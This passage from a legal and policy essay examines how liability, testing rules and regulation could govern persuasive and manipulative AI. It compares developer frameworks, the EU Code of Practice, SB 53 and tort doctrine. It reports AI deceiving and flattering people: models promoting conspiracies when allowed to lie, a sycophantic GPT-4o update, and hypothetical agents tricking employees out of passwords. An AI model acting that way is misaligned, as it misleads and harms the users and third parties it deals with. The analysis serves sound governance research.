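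In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. The new version focuses on severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To qualify for tracking, a risk must also be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its published rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

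This approach has some merit, because most harm from persuasion builds up gradually and a ban on campaigning doesn't make a model worse at explaining things. But investigators have to find misuse first, which is difficult when victims don't notice it. The timing also looks unfortunate, because six months later Hackenburg and colleagues began the experiments in which AI outperformed champion debaters and professional canvassers. Under the old scale, those results would have been a good argument for rating a model high and holding it back.

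Anthropic left persuasion out of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets its capability thresholds. The October 2024 version acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but said the capability was not yet well enough understood to include in the company's commitments. Anthropic has continued to study persuasion, including in the trial where its coding agent swayed professional analysts.

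### The European Union's Code of Practice

In Europe, developers have less freedom to leave manipulation out. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public or to society. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess, including harmful manipulation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore agreed to assess manipulation in Europe, although OpenAI dropped it from its own framework and Anthropic left it out of its policy.

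The Code describes harmful manipulation as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Akbulut and colleagues say that the Code, like Article 5 of the AI Act, defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. That is clearly true of Article 5 but less so of the Code, which counts a significant increase in the ability to persuade or deceive as part of the risk. The Code's definition fits the election case well but is a poor fit for a companion chatbot that endangers a few lonely users.

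Signatories normally have to define measurable risk levels based on what a model can do. They must then evaluate the model, decide whether the risk is acceptable and report to the Commission's AI Office. If the risk isn't acceptable, they must reduce it, for instance by adding safeguards or by restricting or withholding the model. This comes close to making a test result a legal trigger.

The main gap is that each company chooses its own thresholds. Two developers could get the same result in the same trial, and one might release its model while the other held it back. The Commission could use its new enforcement powers to press companies to justify a lenient threshold, but the Code sets no numerical limit on how persuasive a model may be.

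### American statutes and bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models (the most powerful general-purpose models) to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also fall into one of a few categories, which include expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a model escaping human control, and cyberattacks or certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

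This definition would cover persuasion in one unusual case, where an AI agent acting on its own tricked people out of more than $1 billion in a single incident, because the listed crimes include theft by false pretences. It excludes almost everything else. The blender buyers' $80 million is too little, the companion chatbot harmed only one person, and a changed vote is neither an injury nor damage to property. The fraud in the password case is also excluded if a criminal directs the agent, because that counts as human oversight.

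SB 53 also penalises a developer for breaking its own published framework, which the statute defines as a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risks. A court would therefore probably not enforce Google's promises about manipulation where they concern lesser harms. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was amended to follow the Californian law closely and uses much the same definition.

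Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before Congress, called FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Whether they cover manipulation therefore depends on how "dangerous" is defined. If Congress or the regulator adopted California's definition, most persuasive AI would not be covered. A broader definition would let the regulator ask for trials with volunteers.

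The proposals would use the results differently. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, so a bad result could keep it off the market. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This might help the employer if an agent, without being asked to, persuaded employees to reveal a password, but it would not help users who took bad advice from their own assistant.

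### The dual-use objection

A law that treats persuasiveness as dangerous may also discourage useful persuasion. Claude Opus 4.6 raised more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did, and a doctor might want a chatbot that can talk a patient out of a harmful belief about vaccines. A model that does these things well would score highly on a test of efficacy.

In four experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it. When the instructions allowed lying, several leading models could substantially raise belief in a theory, and could also lower it. Participants whose chatbot promoted the conspiracy found it more informative and collaborative than the others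 found theirs, and came away with more trust in AI.

The truth had no consistent advantage in its effect on average belief, but other results were more encouraging. Arguing against a theory produced very large changes in belief more often than arguing for one, and later corrections reversed the effect of arguing for one. Arguing against a theory also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while arguing for it had little effect on them, so the false beliefs might spread less than the change in average opinion suggests.

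These experiments support the objection to a trigger based only on efficacy, because the same model can score well by informing people or by misleading them. But Costello and colleagues also found two ways to separate these uses. Telling a model to provide only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

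A regulator could therefore test how well a model, with its safeguards in place, persuades people of false claims. A model that is good at debunking would pass if it refused to mislead people, and would otherwise need better safeguards before release. This would avoid penalising a model for being good at fundraising or health advice, but it would miss persuasion that uses only true but one-sided claims, which the law mostly permits anyway. The regulator would also need to know what is false, which is easier for a conspiracy theory than for a prediction about the effects of a tax.

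### Reach, later training and the missing line

Another objection is that a persuasion score leaves out a model's reach. The best response is to make the consequences of a test depend on both the score and the reach. The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission consider how many registered users a model has when deciding whether it poses systemic risk, and it presumes a large effect on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the Union. Google likewise considers the scale of a release when it judges the remaining risk. A law could let a developer release a persuasive model to a small group first and require further safeguards before it reached millions, though such a rule would do little against targeted fraud.

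Later training is a harder problem. A regulator can require a developer to repeat the test after each significant update, but it can't easily require this of everyone who downloads an open model and trains it to be more persuasive. In 2025 the European Commission said that someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on the duties of its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and persuasion training can use far less.

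For models that people can download, a sensible test would include trying to train the model to persuade, within a limited budget. The result would be a lower bound on how dangerous a moderately skilled user could make the model, since someone might find a better method after the test. A trigger based on tests is therefore most useful for models that developers keep on their own servers, where they can monitor use and change the safeguards later.

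Perhaps the most basic difficulty is that there is no agreement on how much persuasion is too much. Lawmakers draw somewhat arbitrary lines in other areas, such as the limit for alcohol in a driver's blood, and people accept them. But the alcohol limit has some relation to harm, because researchers have measured how the risk of a crash rises with each drink. They have no similar measurements of how harm rises with persuasion.

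One way round this would be to set the legal threshold at the performance of professional human persuaders, as OpenAI's old scale roughly did for its high rating. But leading models already exceed that level in text conversations. If nearly every new model crosses the threshold, it no longer distinguishes one from another, and blocking them all would deprive the public of many useful products and, in the United States, probably face a constitutional challenge. The threshold could still justify a low-cost duty that applies to all of them, such as reporting results or monitoring for coordinated political messaging.

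### Other early triggers

A law that acts before harm doesn't have to rely on persuasion trials. The table compares them with three alternatives.

| Trigger | Can a regulator observe it before release? | Link to harm from persuasion | How a company might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a persuasion trial | Yes | Moderate, but uncertain outside the laboratory | Weak prompts or strong comparison materials |
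| Computing power used in training | Yes, from the developer's records | Weak | Train a small model specifically to persuade |
| Training data about what sways people | Only with access to the company's files | Probably strong | Collect the data under another name, such as customer feedback |
| Type of use | Usually, from marketing and instructions | Fairly strong for companions and political campaigns | Market a companion as a general assistant |

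The computing power used in training is the easiest trigger to measure. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and SB 53 applies above 10^26. But computing power is a poor guide to persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues made Llama 3.1-8B as persuasive as GPT-4o, although Meta had trained it with only about 7 × 10^23 operations, roughly a fourteenth of the EU's threshold. That estimate applies the usual rule of six operations for each parameter and token to the model's 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and about 15 trillion training tokens (pieces of text). Computing power is better for choosing which developers must run tests than for measuring the danger itself.

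Training data may be better evidence of what a developer is trying to build. A company has few reasons to record how far conversations change people's minds unless it wants to influence them, so the law could require a persuasion trial whenever a developer trains a model on such records. A similar rule could cover data about individual weaknesses, such as which users spend more when they feel lonely.

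Deciding which data to include is difficult. Advertisers routinely record which messages lead to sales, and chatbot companies collect user ratings to improve their products. Even ordinary ratings can teach a model to please people in unhealthy ways. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. It later said training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. A rule broad enough to cover that update would also cover most of the industry.

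Type of use already triggers duties in several laws. New York and California impose duties on companion chatbots because of their purpose, and the AI Act classes systems intended to influence voters as high-risk. Nobody has to measure persuasiveness before these duties apply. They also fall on the deployer, who knows whether the chatbot will sell products or comfort grieving people, while the developer of the underlying model may not.

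But people don't always use a product as its seller describes it. Many of the families suing OpenAI say that their relatives confided in ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. A law based only on intended use could miss such a product, so regulators would also need data on how people use it, which starts to become available only after release.

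## Using rules before and after harm together

Shavell's model treats liability and regulation as separate pressures on a firm that work best together in a middle range of cases. With persuasive AI, each can also strengthen or weaken the other. A test that a developer runs before release can become evidence in a lawsuit years later, and the threat of that lawsuit affects whether the developer runs the test.

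### Test results in court

American courts usually reject a negligence claim if the defendant could not have foreseen the injury. A bad test result makes it hard for a developer to argue that it could not. Suppose a developer's own tests show that a companion chatbot endorses a simulated user's plan to hurt himself in one conversation in 50. If the developer releases the chatbot unchanged and a real user harms himself, his family can use the test results to show that the developer knew of the danger. They may also have a case for punitive damages.

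Good test results help a developer's defence. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that OpenAI defended itself in the *Raine* suit partly by saying that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing, including on users' mental health. Other plaintiffs challenge the testing itself. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company squeezed months of safety tests on GPT-4o into one week. Its *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), filed for a man who spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities with delusions, alleges that his illness was a foreseeable result of curtailed testing.

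*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary standards already have legal force, because American courts consider which precautions were reasonable, not merely which were common. A plaintiff's lawyer could therefore cite Google's threshold for manipulation against a developer that has no such threshold.

A plaintiff who sues over a missing test must show that the test would have prevented her injury. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the test would have revealed the fault, and a 70% chance that the developer would then have fixed it. The combined chance is 42%, so she loses under the 50% rule. If the law had required a fix after a bad result, the chance of a fix would be close to 100%, the combined chance would be nearly 60%, and she would win. A rule that requires both a test and a fix after a bad result can therefore make later lawsuits easier to win.

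Ramakrishnan thinks courts can also help by relaxing the standard of proof. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court allowed an inference of causation where carelessness had raised the risk of exactly the kind of accident that happened. Such an inference would help connect a missing test with a chatbot's behaviour, but would help less in connecting the chatbot's words with the user's decision.

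### Breaking a testing rule, and obeying one

According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. This applies only if the statute aims to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A family suing over a suicide would gain little from proving a breach of California's SB 53, which concerns catastrophes. The New York and California laws on companion chatbots are much more relevant because they require procedures for dealing with talk of suicide.

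Breaking the rules hurts a company in a liability case more than obeying them helps it. By default, compliance is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't rule out liability. A legislature could make it a complete defence, but van der Merwe and colleagues warn that companies would then have less reason to exceed the legal minimum, and that safety practices might stop improving.

The flattering update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 supports Shavell's argument that firms should still face liability claims even if they have met every requirement. OpenAI says in *expanding on sycophancy* that its pre-release evaluations generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test that tracked flattery.

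A narrower defence would cover only the version of the model the developer tested, and only the risks the test measured. If a shopping assistant passed a test for false statements, its developer could use the defence against a claim about false statements, but not against one about a hidden commission. This would give developers a reason to test for more kinds of fault.

### Why a developer might prefer not to know

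Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages developers from investigating risks, because a record of their findings may help a plaintiff prove causation and show that the developer knew of the danger. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same incentive not to investigate, but regulators require them to test their products and report the results.

An invented example shows how strong the incentive not to test can be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a shopping assistant has a fault that would cost its users $80 million. A $100,000 test would certainly find the fault, and fixing it would cost $5 million. If the company never tests, it pays for 0.3% of the harm, or $48,000 on average. If it tests, finds the fault and sells the assistant anyway, the test record raises that share to 3% and triples the damages, for an expected payment of $7.2 million. The company would therefore choose the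 $5 million fix if it found the fault. This makes the average cost of testing $1.1 million, about 23 times the cost of not testing, although the test and fix would save users an expected $16 million.

Courts could narrow the gap by penalising companies that skip the test. If skipping it also raised the share to 3%, the company would expect to pay $480,000, still less than the cost of testing. If skipping it tripled the damages as well, the company would expect to pay $1.44 million, more than the cost of testing. A regulator could get the same result with a fine of about $1.1 million for not testing, provided the company was sure to pay it, and nobody would have to find a victim first.

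The same incentive affects how companies release their models. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers has logs that may link it to a fraud. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, victims will find it harder to prove which model the criminal used. Ramakrishnan points out that liability can reward the riskier choice. He thinks strict liability would make this worse, since a negligence rule at least lets a jury hold the risky release against the company.

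Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring companies to investigate and document risks, or treating such work as evidence that they were careful. Ramakrishnan considers extra damages for developers that fail to look for harms, disclose them or hire independent evaluators. He also suggests making directors personally liable after some catastrophes. But these penalties apply only after someone wins a lawsuit, so they would seldom reach the seller of the blender. Ramakrishnan doubts that they would be enough, and concludes that the law must require testing and let independent parties check it.

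Another option is to limit how developers' disclosures can be used in court. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of an accident out of suits for damages, but allows lawyers to use its investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI could keep a developer's report to the regulator, including its analysis of what went wrong, out of such suits, while leaving the underlying logs available as evidence. Protecting the logs as well would encourage more candour, but it would take away the best evidence a bereaved family is likely to have.

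### A model of trial and approval

The economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles have tried to work out the best combination formally, and have changed their answer. In their 2023 model, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a developer chooses how novel a system to build. The more novel it is, the less anyone knows about the harm it might do to others. Requiring approval before release isn't enough, because the developer still builds something too risky. Liability alone works if the developer can pay for all the harm, but not if its liability is limited. If testing is cheap, a mandatory trial combined with liability comes close to the best outcome without requiring approval, even when liability is limited.

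Everyone in the 2023 model agrees about the risks. The May 2026 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles) drops that assumption. In this version, the developer is more optimistic than society, the regulator can't observe how optimistic the developer is, and the best policy has two stages.

1. The regulator compares the benefit of the system with the expected harm to its users and everyone else. If the benefit is at least as large, the developer may release it to everybody. If not, the regulator allows only a trial with a limited number of users.
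2. After the trial, the regulator makes the comparison again with whatever it has learned. It then permits full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

This example applies the model's formulas to invented numbers. A chatbot is worth $100 to each of 10 million people in each of two periods, and the developer charges them the full $100. For each user, it does either $20 or $400 of harm to other people. Society puts the chance of the higher figure at 30%, so it expects $134 of harm, more than the $100 benefit. The developer puts that chance at 5%, so it expects only $39. A trial with a share s of the population reveals the true figure with probability s^0.2, so a trial with a thousandth of the population has a 25% chance of revealing it.

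| Policy | Users in the first period | Average net benefit to society over both periods |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 10 million | −$680 million |
| Liability for actual harm | 10 million | $220 million |
| Tax on expected harm | 3.7 million | $334 million |
| Trial and approval | 2.5 million | $339 million |

Under liability, the developer expects to pay $39 in damages for each $100 sale, so it releases the chatbot to everyone. If the harm turns out to be $400, it withdraws the chatbot, but only after a period of full use. This row also assumes that victims recover everything they lose. If the developer had to pay for only 0.3% of the harm, it would keep selling even after learning that the harm was $400, and the outcome would be the same as with no regulation.

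A tax on expected harm charges the developer $134 per user in advance, whatever the developer believes. The developer loses $34 on each trial user, but it accepts too many such losses because it is overconfident that the trial will go well. To correct this, the regulator would have to adjust the tax to the developer's true beliefs, which it can't observe. If asked, the developer would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. Although the tax doesn't fully correct for overconfidence, society loses less than 2% of the possible benefit in this example, so the tax works almost as well as approval.

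The case for approval is stronger if the chatbot manipulates its own users. In the basic model, people who expect a product to harm them pay less for it. Manipulated users ignore the harm and pay the full price, so the developer loses nothing by harming them. Guerreiro and colleagues find that this widens the gap between what the developer does and what society needs, but that the two-stage policy still closes it.

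The 2026 result doesn't show that liability is unnecessary, because the model begins with a system that the developer has already designed. It therefore leaves out the design choice that made approval insufficient in 2023. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to design a safer system, and approval can then correct for the developer's optimism at release. Together, the two versions support using both liability and approval.

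### What a limited trial could miss

In the 2026 model, harm in the trial differs from long-run harm only by random variation that averages out to zero. Slow manipulation would violate this assumption. A companion chatbot may do little damage in the first month and a lot after a year, once its user has stopped seeing friends. If a harm that would eventually reach $400 per user came to only $80 during the trial, the regulator would compare the $80 with the $100 benefit and approve the release.

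A trial that relies on what users report can miss hidden manipulation, as OpenAI's experience with the flattering update suggests. The regulator can detect it more easily by comparing trial users with a control group. Suppose 30% of buyers choose the worse blender on their own and 50% choose it with the assistant. A trial with about 100 people in each group would probably reveal the difference, even if none of them noticed the manipulation.

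Detecting rare injuries requires far larger groups. Suppose 1 in 1,000 lonely users would seriously harm themselves over six months without a chatbot, and 1.5 in 1,000 would with one. Researchers would need about 78,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A large developer could run such a study by releasing a product in stages, though it would have to stop the release as soon as early results suggested harm.

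The results of a limited trial also depend on who takes part. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a real example. A restricted group of users may reveal a lot about a model's abilities, but if the group includes no criminals, the trial won't show how they would use the model.

A trial is also of little use if withdrawal comes too late. Under the model, the best policy for irreversible releases is to permit those with a positive expected value and forbid the rest. Elections are close to this case, since withdrawing a chatbot afterward does not change the votes already cast.

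### Monitoring, incident reports and fines

Monitoring after release can catch some of what a trial misses without requiring a regulator to read private conversations. The operator of a shopping assistant could give a random 1% of customers a version without sales instructions, compare what each group buys, and report only the totals. Companies already run comparisons like this to see which features people prefer. For companion chatbots, useful measures would include how often people try to leave and then stay, and how their contact with friends changes over a year. The latter would require surveys of volunteers.

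These figures would also help a plaintiff estimate the probability of causation, so a company that feared lawsuits would collect them only if the law required it.

Incident reporting collects individual cases that averages hide. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but its definition of these incidents leaves out nearly all harm from persuasion. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. From July 2027, California will also require operators of companion chatbots to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. A high number could mean either that many users are in distress or that the chatbot is good at recognising distress.

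A company can report only the harm it notices, so incident reports will be more useful for suicides and stolen passwords than for bad purchases. The law could also let relatives, employees and outside researchers file reports. A single report is weak evidence of causation, but 20 similar ones would give a regulator good reason to demand the company's logs.

Fines that don't require proof of harm to a victim make these duties enforceable. A regulator could fine a company for skipping a test, hiding a bad result or failing to report an incident, all of which are easier to prove than manipulation. If the regulator catches one offender in four, a company that saves $1 million by not monitoring its assistant should face a fine of more than $4 million.

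### Liability at the centre or in the gaps

Van der Merwe and colleagues see tort law as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives, and as a useful supplement afterwards. Courts can respond to new situations without waiting for an agency to update its rules. Courts are also harder for an industry to influence, because there are many of them. But victims may struggle to prove causation, and a final judgment can take years or decades. The companies most eager to release a model may also be the ones that most underestimate its dangers, so the threat of future damages would deter them less than it should.

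Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that the basic problem is that developers don't bear the risks they create, which liability addresses directly. Regulators know less about the technology than developers and must write their rules before they see what goes wrong. Rules also tend to require known precautions, while strict liability gives companies an incentive to find new ones.

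Weil illustrates his proposal for punitive damages in near-miss cases with an AI system that deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, causing each of them $100,000 of harm. If deploying the system also carried a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, so each victim should receive another $20 million in punitive damages. That is 200 times the compensation for the actual harm, far above the ratios that the Supreme Court normally accepts. Weil acknowledges this obstacle and thinks state courts or legislatures could reform the doctrine.

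The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Weil would require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, and would let them deploy a model only if they could insure it or cover the liability themselves. Someone would have to measure those capabilities first, and he concedes that his proposal is a hybrid of the two approaches. Van der Merwe and colleagues want liability to continue after regulation is in place. Ramakrishnan has since moved further towards regulation. In 2024 he said strict government rules for AI might be premature, but he now says that dangerous capabilities are emerging.

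They differ more on what disagreement about risk implies. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, argues that liability works even when experts disagree, because a court can wait to see what happens. In the 2026 model, disagreement is the reason liability fails. Both points are sound. A court can award damages without a consensus, but damages deter a developer only if it expects to pay them. Compulsory insurance could bring in a more cautious judge of the risk if insurers had good data on manipulation, but they have very little.

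Van der Merwe and colleagues have the better argument about most manipulation, and Weil's own reasoning helps explain why. He accepts that a tax suits climate change better than liability does, because the harm is spread widely and nobody can trace it to a particular emission. He prefers liability for AI because he expects its harms to be more concentrated and traceable. A suicide after months of recorded conversations fits that description fairly well, but two million bad purchases don't, and neither, as Weil accepts, does a changed election result.

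Weil acknowledges other limits of liability that matter here too. Liability would do little about influence campaigns run from abroad, because a foreign company may have no assets in the victim's country and governments are often immune from suit. It also gives companies too little reason to pay for research that their competitors can use for free. Developing a reliable test for manipulation would be research of this kind, so a government might have to fund it.

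### The four cases compared

The table applies the determinants of liability, together with the possibility of testing, to the four cases from the beginning.

| | Companion chatbot | Shopping assistant | Election messages | Stolen password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the victim notice? | A death or injury, yes; slow isolation, seldom | Seldom | Seldom | Usually, after the theft |
| Is it worth suing? | Yes, for a serious injury | Not for one buyer; possibly for a group or a competitor | No, as voters lose no money | Often, for the employer |
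| Can she prove the cause? | With difficulty, using transcripts | For buyers as a group, but seldom for one | For voters as a group, but seldom for one | The deception, often; which model, seldom |
| Can the defendant pay? | Large developers can; start-ups may not | Usually | Large developers can; campaigns may not | The developer usually can; the intruder is missing |
| Can anyone test for it in advance? | Crisis responses, yes; long-term effects, poorly | Yes, with the seller's instructions | Persuasiveness and accuracy, yes; the effect on the result, no | Willingness to impersonate, yes; every misuse, no |
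| Best mix of rules | Liability, crisis tests and long-term monitoring | Deception rules, audits and fines, with group claims in reserve | Disclosure, accuracy tests and monitoring before the vote | Required safeguards and misuse monitoring, with negligence claims |

Liability is most useful in the companion case, because families have reason to sue and their lawsuits can uncover faults that no regulator thought to test for. A legislature should also require tests of how the chatbot responds to a crisis, and make start-ups carry insurance so that they can pay damages. Users who become isolated without suffering an obvious injury will rarely sue, so monitoring has to cover them.

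For the shopping assistant, private lawsuits can be a backup, because a regulator can act with the seller's instructions as its only evidence, and a fine per sale can remove the profit. Random audits of large sellers would be a better use of money than more tests of the developer's general model, which doesn't yet contain the seller's instructions.

Damages are of almost no use in the election case, and the First Amendment rules out much of the regulation that might otherwise help. LawAI reports that more than half of American states have laws on deceptive AI campaign media, but these do little about a text conversation that makes accurate, one-sided claims. The remaining options are modest: telling voters they are talking to an AI, testing whether models invent facts when they argue about politics, and requiring developers to monitor their systems for coordinated campaigns. Monitoring has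 to produce results within days, because a report published after the vote can help only with the next election.

In the password case, the law has to work through the developer because the intruder has disappeared. If a test shows that a model readily poses as a colleague and asks for passwords, the developer should add safeguards and watch for accounts that use the model this way. Ignoring the result would help the employer to sue, because the test made the misuse foreseeable. But American negligence law often denies compensation for purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan proposes a new duty of care for developers whose AI agents commit what would be fraud if a human did it. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design would go further by making the developer strictly liable for such conduct, but only if the user neither intended nor could have foreseen it. An intruder who orders an agent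 to steal a password intends the theft, so the employer would still have to prove that the developer was careless.
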